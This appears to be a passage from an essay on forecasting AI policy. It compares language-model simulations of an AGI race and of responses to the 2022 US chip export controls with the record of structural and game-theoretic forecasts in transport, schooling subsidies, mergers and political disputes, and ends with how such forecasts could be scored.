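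The models also played less varied games than the people did. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to group similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. The people used all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three of them and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. This is partly to be expected, because 60 runs of a single model are more like 60 games by one person than like games by 60 people. An analyst who used one model to play every company in an industry would make them all play with the same habits.

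A language model can match the human average and still make its choices differently from people. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, almost the same rate as people, yet more than half of its races fitted none of the eleven patterns. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of people's choices, but it helped little in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's. If a policy changed how rivals behaved, the model would therefore predict people's responses poorly.

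Claude Opus 5 matched the payoff calculations more closely than people did. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when the risk was high. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it also chose Safe at 60%. If both players use the same fixed strategy, these choices earn them the most: 61.2 each from Unsafe at 10%, and 59 each from Safe at the higher levels. However, two copies of one model tend to make the same choice, so they can reach the better equilibrium more easily than two strangers can.

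GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 12% to 15% of the time at all three levels of maximum risk. The three Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the maximum risk rose. Gemini 3 Flash's rate, for example, fell from 100% at a maximum risk of 10% to 54% at 90%.

Small changes in the instructions can affect a model's choices more than the rules of the game do. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive to the models in six ways, from very cautious to very willing to gamble. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to gamble was almost unrelated to how they acted in the race. If an analyst tells a model to play a bold chief executive and the model then races, the result mostly reflects the description.

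The story used to present the game can also affect a model's choices. Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model outside the main comparison, never chose Unsafe at any level of risk when the story was about technology companies, but did so up to a third of the time in other stories with identical rules. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 17% of those that required it to calculate an expected payoff. Pham and colleagues did not give this test to the seven main models, so their results do not show how well those models understood the race.

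Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two smallest OpenAI models. The rate of unsafe choices did not rise steadily as players were added. GPT-5-nano's rate rose from 16% to 27% and then fell to 22%, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 83% and 87%. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these results cannot establish whether fewer developers would be safer, a point on which race models' predictions differ.

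### Thirteen actors and the 2022 chip controls

A race with a fixed table of payoffs is much simpler than real policy. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate how 13 actors would respond to the October 2022 US controls on advanced chip exports to China. The actors included both governments, Nvidia, American and Chinese AI labs, the Chinese chipmakers SMIC and Huawei, TSMC, the European Union and Taiwan.

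Le and colleagues gave each of these actors a profile instead of a payoff formula. They built the profile from public records, such as the actor's past positions, company filings and lobbying disclosures. It also set out the actor's objectives, the outcomes it would refuse to accept and its general attitude to AI. Published scenarios of AI's future, including *AI 2027*, supplied further background. A profile gives a simulated actor more realistic detail than a formula does, but makes the actor's goal harder to inspect. A reader can't tell how much revenue the model playing Nvidia would give up for faster export licences, or whether it would give the same answer twice.

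In one version, the actors spent ten rounds trying to persuade each other. Their positions followed commercial interest more than nationality:

| Position | Actors that took it |
|---|---|
| Expand the controls | The US executive and Congress |
| Adjust the thresholds to allow more sales | Chipmakers and AI labs in both countries, TSMC, foreign toolmakers, the EU and India |
| Keep the controls as they were | The Chinese government and Taiwan |

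The model playing the Chinese government treated the controls as a reason to build up China's own industry. The model playing Taiwan gave weight to the protection the island gets from factories that other countries depend on.

The actors rarely changed position, doing so once in 370 opportunities when DeepSeek-V3 played them and 13 times in 390 when Qwen2.5-72B did. Le and colleagues conclude that material interests limit persuasion. But the actors' profiles specified what they wanted and what they would refuse, so some of this consistency came from the instructions. Actual US policy has been far less steady, with reversals since 2022 that happened partly because a new administration brought in new officials, which a profile fixed in 2022 could not represent.

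In another version, the actors could propose joint projects and commit to them. None of the 77 coalitions they formed included both American and Chinese actors. The actors planned two rival chip industries, with projects such as a factory in Arizona that would be closed to China and a $50 billion Chinese investment fund. When Le and colleagues required each actor to include a partner from the other side, 37 of 72 coalitions had both American and Chinese members. Those deals covered less advanced chips and an end to retaliation, but not the most advanced chips.

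An analyst could present the first result as evidence that the United States and China would not cooperate, or the second as evidence that they could. The actors' goals were the same in both, and only the instruction about partners changed. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that policymakers should not base consequential decisions on simulations like these unless there are clear limits on how developers build, test and use them.

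### Comparing simulations with events

Le and colleagues did not score the chip simulation against what happened, because their benchmark covers only policies from 2024 onwards. The benchmark does score predictions about other AI policies, including whether a policy passed, whom it affected and whether it helped or harmed them.

Simulating the actors separately made some of these predictions worse. A language model scored 0.77 out of 1 at predicting whether a measure would help or harm each actor when a single request covered all of them. Separately simulated actors scored 0.65 when they could not communicate, and three rounds of messages raised this only to 0.70. Le and colleagues suggest that a single request works better because gains and losses are relative. For example, a rule that hurts large platforms may help their customers, which is easier to predict when the same request covers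 both.

Predicting what actors would do was much harder. In a test of 2,466 cases, a model had to list every public action that an actor took in response to a measure, such as lobbying, suing or complying. The score, from 0 to 1, falls if the model invents actions or misses real ones. Always answering "comply" scored 0.12. The best result was 0.25, from Qwen2.5-72B with a record of what each actor had done before. In a version of the test with shorter records, the same model predicted a response almost every time and recognised only about 1% of the cases in which the actor had done nothing in public.

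The benchmark also compares descriptions of goals with records of past behaviour. Telling the models what each actor wanted and feared improved GPT-3.5's and Qwen's predictions of gains and losses, but lowered DeepSeek's score from 0.61 to 0.45. Adding examples of how earlier measures had affected actors brought all three models' scores to between 0.70 and 0.72. In the test of actions, DeepSeek did better when given an actor's reasons for its past conduct than when given a plain list of that conduct, while Qwen did slightly worse.

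This seems to favour extending past patterns over reasoning from goals, but most of the measures in the test resemble earlier ones, where past behaviour is most useful. The argument for structural models concerns policies without a precedent. The profiles also described goals only briefly, so the test does not show how well a carefully estimated objective would do.

A model given only the measure scored 0.80 at predicting whether it would pass, where the score averages accuracy on measures that passed and measures that failed. Predictions based only on the measure's jurisdiction scored higher, at 0.86. Adding the events that led up to the measure raised the model's score to 0.89. Much of the apparent political insight in such tests may therefore be knowledge of which legislatures pass most of what they consider.

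### When a model already knows the answer

A language model may appear to predict an event that it read about in training. In the chip simulation, the model playing the US executive planned, before bargaining began, to extend the controls to Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, as the real government did in October 2023. Nvidia designed those chips for the Chinese market in response to the October 2022 controls, and Le and colleagues limit actors' records to information from before the simulated decision. The model therefore probably learned about the chips, and perhaps about the later rule, from its training data.

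In the simulation, the model playing American chipmakers then offered data on Chinese substitutes in return for legal protection and faster licences, and the executive agreed to adjust the thresholds instead. This bargaining moved the simulated outcome away from what actually happened. Someone who compared only the starting position with real events could conclude that the simulated government was realistic, when it may have been repeating what had already happened.

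Using older models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Le and colleagues relied mainly on a version of GPT-3.5 that its developer described as trained on data up to September 2021. When asked about six outcomes from 2023 or later, it still answered four correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all six correctly. A small Qwen model answered only one correctly, but in another test it reproduced most of the later events. Older models also tend to reason less well, which could explain a poor score, and a good score could still come from memory.

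*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), which reviews tests of language models on past market data, warns that a model may have learned a fact even if it fails to recall it when asked. Removing names may not stop a model from recognising an episode, because other details can identify it. For example, a simulated ban by one great power on exports of advanced chips to another would be easy to recognise even if the countries were renamed.

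Predicting events that have not happened yet avoids the problem. Le and colleagues have recorded 68 dated predictions about pending measures and plan to score them after the current US Congress adjourns in January 2027. The predictions cover only whether the measures become law, so they will not test how well simulated companies and governments respond to those measures.

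## How well structural and game-theoretic forecasts have done

Since the 1970s, researchers outside AI have compared structural and game-theoretic predictions with what actually happened. The models have done best at predicting how large numbers of people would respond to something new, and worse at predicting how a few rivals would respond to each other.

### A railway nobody had used

In 1973, official forecasters expected Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a new railway around San Francisco, to carry about 15% of journeys to work. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, the economist Daniel McFadden (2002) recalls that his team forecast 6.3%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%.

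The official forecast relied loosely on a gravity model, which divides a city into zones and assumes travel between two zones rises with their size and falls with the time it takes. Such a model can't represent a kind of transport that doesn't exist yet very well. McFadden's team instead surveyed individual travellers and modelled how each would choose among the options.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can work for a new railway. Suppose commuters' choices between cars and buses imply that a journey loses 0.05 of its value for each minute it takes and 0.5 for each dollar it costs. In the logit model, each option's share is proportional to exp(value):

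| | Minutes | Cost | Value | Share without train | Share with train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Car** | 30 | $2 | −2.5 | 62% | 45% |
| **Bus** | 50 | $1 | −3 | 38% | 27% |
| **Train** | 40 | $2 | −3 | – | 27% |

The forecaster doesn't need records of train journeys, because the train is a new combination of time and cost, and commuters have already had to weigh these against each other. Marschak used the same kind of link to past variation to forecast the effect of a new tax.

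McFadden concedes that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons. It overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, so it underestimated how much access to stations by car or bus mattered. It also forecast that 14.9% of commuters would take the bus, when 12.2% did, and that 55.8% would drive alone, when 59.9% did. A planner who used the model to decide how much parking to build at stations could have made a costly mistake.

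The error on buses may come partly from the logit model itself. In the example, the train takes the same proportion of riders from cars as from buses. If commuters see a train as more like a bus than a car, the model will predict too many bus riders.

McFadden doesn't think commuters calculate as the model assumes. He suggests that people learn rules of thumb that keep their choices close to their own interests, so a model of self-interest can still be approximately right. Commuters make the same journey hundreds of times a year, so they have many chances to learn such rules.

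### Predicting a subsidy from families that never received it

Mexico's PROGRESA programme paid families to keep their children in school, and a randomised experiment measured its effects. *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2002) tests a structural model of parents' decisions about schooling and having children against that experiment. Todd and Wolpin estimated the model only from families that had not received the subsidy, used it to predict the subsidy's effects, and compared those predictions with the experimental results.

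Families that had never received a subsidy could provide evidence about its effects because their children could earn different wages. Suppose a family has an income of 100 and a child who could earn 30. With a subsidy of 10 for attending school, the family has 110 if the child goes to school and 130 if the child works. A family with an income of 110 and a child who could earn 20 faces the same choice without a subsidy. The model can therefore predict that the first family, once offered the subsidy, will behave as the second already does.

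*Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* reports that the predicted effects were similar to the experimental results. This is strong evidence for the method, but the existing data contained a close equivalent to the subsidy, namely differences in wages. If families had also taken the payments as a sign that schooling was more valuable than they had thought, those differences would not have revealed that response.

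The experiment had also taken place before Todd and Wolpin tested their model, so they were not forecasting an unknown result. *Using Mergers to Test a Model of Oligopoly* (Weinberg and Hosken, 2008) reviews several similar tests in labour and development economics. In one, Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a model of women's choices about work, marriage and welfare in US states with generous benefits, then tested it on states with low benefits. The researchers in all of these studies concluded that their models were useful, though economists may be less likely to publish a test that their own model fails.

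### Prices after mergers

Mergers are a harder test because companies respond to each other. Competition authorities often have to predict whether a merger will raise prices before deciding whether to allow it. In a merger simulation, economists estimate how buyers switch between products and infer each company's costs from the prices it charges. They then solve the model for new prices with the two merging companies under one owner.

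Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies sell similar products that cost 30 to make. Each sells 60 units, minus twice its own markup, plus its rival's markup. As competitors, both choose a markup of 20 and charge 50. If one company owns both products, some of the sales it loses by raising the price of one go to the other, so the simulation predicts that it will raise both markups to 30 and both prices to 60, an increase of 20%.

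Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, applied this method to five US airline mergers from the 1980s and found that it did not generally forecast prices accurately. Weinberg and Hosken, who say the study covered six mergers, report that its forecasts were off by an average of 11 percentage points with one model of demand and 9 with another. Peters traced much of the error to airlines not competing the way the model assumed.

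The results from consumer goods are also uneven:

| Products | Simulated price rise | Actual price rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Motor oil** (Pennzoil and Quaker State) | Usually below 5% | About 4–8% |
| **Breakfast syrup** (Log Cabin and Mrs. Butterworth) | Usually 5–20% | None |
| **Always sanitary pads** | About 1% | 8% |
| **Tampax tampons** | About 1% | 5% |
| **Paracetamol in Sweden** | 34% | 42% |

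The figures for motor oil and syrup come from Weinberg and Hosken. An authority that relied on the forecasts and could investigate only one of those mergers would have picked the wrong one. Changes in demand explained little of the forecast error, and production costs would have had to change by an implausible 15% or more to explain it.

The figures for pads and tampons concern Procter & Gamble's 1997 purchase of Tambrands. *More Evidence on the Performance of Merger Simulations* (Weinberg, 2010) compared their prices with those of shops' own brands. Several of its demand estimates were inconsistent with the theory behind the simulation. Two versions were usable, one of them only after Weinberg set an important number by hand.

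The Swedish case is the most useful of these tests because the economists made their forecast before the merger. GlaxoSmithKline wanted to buy AstraZeneca Tika, its only competitor in the Swedish paracetamol market. Björnerstedt and Verboven simulated the purchase for the competition authority during its investigation (*Does Merger Simulation Work?*, 2013). Their preferred model predicted that paracetamol prices would rise by 34% if the merger saved no costs. Prices rose by 42%, almost all of it within a month.

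The same study gave the authority seven other predictions, based on different assumptions about demand, competition and cost savings. They ranged from a 0.1% fall in prices to a 28.4% rise. The authority approved the merger in April 2009 and wrote that the simulations had not shown a significant price increase, although only one of the eight supported that reading. It also expected the coming deregulation of pharmacies to attract new competitors, but few entered the market.

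The model that did best implied markups of about 49% of price, which roughly matched the companies' reported costs and gave Björnerstedt and Verboven a reason to prefer it. The main alternative implied markups of only 16%. A forecaster with several models of an AI company could run a similar check, such as comparing each model's implied profit margins with the company's accounts.

Björnerstedt and Verboven's model was less accurate on the details. It predicted that GlaxoSmithKline, the smaller seller, would raise its prices by about 60% and AstraZeneca Tika by 21%, but both raised them by similar percentages. It predicted that prices of aspirin-type painkillers, which other companies sold, would rise by 0.8%, but they rose by 11%. In the article's final version, they consider whether costs had gone up or the companies were partly colluding.

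A much larger test suggests that simulations are better at comparing mergers than at predicting exact prices. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026) examines 101 completed mergers in consumer goods. The simulations identified the mergers with large price rises better than simpler methods did, including rules based on market structure, but they typically predicted larger price rises than those that occurred. One possible reason is that authorities try to block the most harmful mergers, so the completed ones may have been less harmful than the simulations' inputs would suggest.

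Weinberg and Hosken describe a study in which Christian Rojas used a large increase in the US beer tax to test models of how brewers compete. Models in which brewers competed on price predicted the change in beer prices well, but models in which they colluded did not. Forecasting the effect of a tax on computing power would similarly require knowing how chipmakers and cloud companies compete.

### Game theorists against students

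Merger economists have a lot of price and sales data, but someone forecasting a political or business dispute may have only a description of the parties and what they want. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tested whether game theorists could predict the outcomes of six real disputes from such descriptions. The disputes included a nurses' strike, a steel company's investment decision and a conflict over pay in American football.

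Participants chose the decision they thought most likely from a list. Random guessing would have been right 27% of the time on average. Twenty-one game theorists were right 37% of the time, compared with 28% for people, mostly students, who used their own judgement. Green also had groups, again mostly students, act out each dispute in the roles of the parties. These groups reached the same decision as the real parties 64% of the time.

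Even the game theorists' small advantage came almost entirely from one dispute. *Role Play Works* reports that in the five disputes where the parties interacted, the game theorists were right 28% of the time and the unaided judges 27%. Those averages imply that the game theorists were right roughly 80% of the time in the remaining dispute. In that one, a drug company's board decided what to do about one of its products and consumers played no active part, so there was no opponent to anticipate.

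Green suspected the choice of disputes might have put the game theorists at a disadvantage, so in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004) he added three disputes of the kinds they preferred. Across eight disputes, game theorists were right 31% of the time, students using their own judgement 32%, and role-players 62%.

These results are clearer evidence against game theorists as forecasters than against game theory. Green defined game theory as whatever game theorists do when faced with a practical forecasting problem. He neither required them to write down a game nor gave them measured payoffs. Six of the game theorists who declined to take part said game theory was not appropriate for the problems, and four said they had too little information.

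*Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* argues that the design of the 2002 study favoured game theory. For example, theorists could skip disputes they found hard to predict, and nine of the 21 theorists forecast only some of the original five disputes. The number of disputes is also small. A hundred forecasts about six disputes provide much less evidence than forecasts about a hundred disputes, because one unusual outcome can make many forecasters wrong at once.

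Role-playing may have worked better because each person had to react to what the others did, instead of working out both sides' moves alone. Green describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, acted out how rival generators would behave in a new market. The executives ignored the results because they were so different from what they had expected. A manager later told Green that game theory had been no help, while the role-playing exercise "had already foretold the future".

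Simulating each actor with a language model did not bring the same benefit in the tests by Le and colleagues.

### A claim of 90% accuracy

The best-known record in political forecasting belongs to the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (not Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote the model of the AGI race). In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (2011) describes how his original model works. Experts estimate each actor's position on an issue, how much the issue matters to it, and how much influence it has. The model then calculates, for every pair of actors, whether either would gain by challenging the other.

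If A challenges B, the model takes the chance that B resists, S, from how much B cares about the issue. If B resists, A prevails with probability P, which depends on the two sides' power and the support they expect from others. A's expected value from the challenge is

(1 − S) × value of winning + S × [P × value of winning + (1 − P) × value of losing]

Suppose winning is worth 10 to A and losing is worth 0. If B gives in half the time, and A wins 60% of the time when B resists, then challenging B is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 to A. A therefore challenges B if leaving B alone is worth less than 8.

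Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, reported that Bueno de Mesquita's model was right about 90% of the time, and Bueno de Mesquita puts the number of cases at more than 1,700. Feder told the Hoover Institution that the agency made the forecasts before the events. Forecasting events in advance is a much better test than fitting a model to history. But Bueno de Mesquita admits that the meaning of the 90% is unclear, because most of the assessments he refers to don't explain how accuracy was measured.

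How accurate forecasts appear can depend heavily on what counts as correct. Suppose forecasters predict the outcome of a dispute on a scale from 0 to 100, and any forecast within 20 points of the actual outcome counts as correct. Someone who knew nothing about the dispute could always say 50 and be correct whenever the outcome fell between 30 and 70.

Green pointed out that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out a more demanding measure in the same evaluation: the model predicted the exact outcome about 60% of the time, twice as often as the analysts, and was right when it and the analysts disagreed. If so, the model's 90% accuracy reflects what the analysts already knew, and the model made their forecasts more precise.

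The original model did less well on decisions by the European Union, where outside researchers compared it with other methods. Christopher Achen found that a weighted average of governments' positions, which doesn't model threats, beliefs or equilibrium, was at least as accurate as any of the more complex models. If three governments want 0, 40 and 100 on some scale, and the first has twice the weight of each of the others, the forecast is (2 × 0 + 40 + 100)/4 = 35.

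Bueno de Mesquita attributes the weaker results to the EU's cooperative decision-making, since he designed the model for disputes in which actors can coerce each other. His newer model allows for uncertainty about whether an opponent will fight back, and he reports that it beat the alternatives in most tests on EU data.

A forecaster could apply either model to an AI bill by asking experts where companies, agencies and lawmakers stand. But the models take these positions as inputs, so any mistake the experts made about what a company actually wanted would carry over into the forecast. The forecast would also cover only the fate of the bill. Predicting how much safety testing a lab does after the bill becomes law requires a different model.

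### Structural parameters that drift

A structural model can also fail because parameters it treats as fixed change over time. In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2007), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez let some of the parameters in a standard model of the US economy vary. They found strong evidence that these parameters had changed, including those that describe how firms set prices and how the Federal Reserve responds to the economy.

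Such models usually assume that each firm has a fixed chance of being able to change its price in a given quarter. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez found that the estimated pricing parameters moved with inflation, and concluded that this cast doubt on the standard way of modelling prices.

Suppose a firm changes its price whenever inflation has left it 4% out of date. It will do so every two years at 2% inflation and every six months at 8%. A model that treats the two-year interval as fixed will fail when inflation rises, even though the firm's goals haven't changed, while a model that treats the 4% threshold as fixed will predict the new interval correctly.

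Drift can therefore mean that people's goals have changed, or that the modeller held the wrong thing fixed. AI forecasters also have to choose what to hold fixed. ITIF, for example, assumed that chipmakers spend a fixed share of revenue on research, although companies choose that share themselves.

### How AI differs from the successful cases

Structural forecasts can succeed even when the policy change is large. BART was an entirely new way to travel, and the Swedish merger produced the largest price rise in the table above. The forecasts for BART and PROGRESA worked because each was a new combination of things whose effects researchers could already measure. In AI, a tax on computing power fits that description better than a power to halt training runs.

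It is also easier to predict what share of a large group will do something than what a single decision maker will do. If each of 1,000 commuters independently has a 6.3% chance of taking the train, the share who take it will almost always be between about 4% and 9%, because mistakes about individuals tend to cancel out. But a single lab either pauses or doesn't, so a model that correctly gives a 60% chance of a pause will seem wrong four times in ten. It would take about 100 independent cases to tell such a model apart from a coin toss.

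Commuters also have little reason to worry about what any other commuter will do, whereas AI labs and governments watch their rivals closely. In the merger studies, some of the worst errors came from how companies responded to each other. Green reviews work that is more encouraging for AI. Pankaj Ghemawat and Anita McGahan, who studied competition between makers of electricity generators, suggested that game theory should forecast best when a few competitors know each other well and meet repeatedly. The leading AI labs fit that description, but they have had only a few years to learn how their rivals behave, and their strategies have kept changing.

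The goals are harder to measure too. McFadden's team could ask thousands of commuters how they travelled, and Björnerstedt and Verboven had 7,240 monthly observations of painkiller sales. Nobody has a comparable record of how much profit an AI lab will give up to lower the risk of a catastrophe.

### Scoring models of AI policy

The race and export-control models described earlier mostly predict directions and thresholds, without a date by which an observer could judge them wrong. Ma, Wang and Zhu estimate the Chinese income lost to US controls, but checking that figure directly would require knowing what China's income would have been without the controls. The study of the 2007 export rule comes closer to a test, and its results for importers went against the model's logic. In the experiment with people racing for a prize, the researchers scored their own registered predictions, and the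 main ones failed.

Race models make different predictions about whether rivals slow down or speed up when one developer holds back. A forecaster could have used OpenAI's pause in September 2026 to test them, by recording both predictions on September 20 and comparing them with how much computing power rivals then put into training. But the pause lasted only eleven days, and rivals may have seen it as a response to an accident rather than a commitment to go slower. Outsiders also rarely see how companies divide their computing power.

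A new law would provide a better opportunity to compare structural forecasts with forecasts from past trends. Suppose that a structural model gives an 80% chance that, within a year of a new safety law, a lab will test its next system for at least four weeks longer, while a forecast from past trends gives 40%. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the lab tests for at least four weeks longer, the structural model scores 0.04 and the trend forecast 0.36. If it doesn't, they score 0.64 and 0.16.

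One such result would be weak evidence, because an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. Forecasters could get more evidence by making the same kind of prediction for every company the law covers, and for smaller responses such as hiring auditors or delaying particular features. They would also need to state in advance which version of the model they were using. Otherwise, as with the eight simulations in Sweden, someone could find a version that fitted almost any outcome.

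Predictions about what companies would do under a law can't be scored if the law doesn't pass, so a forecaster has to score them separately from predictions about whether it will pass. All the predictions that Le and colleagues have recorded are about whether a law will pass.
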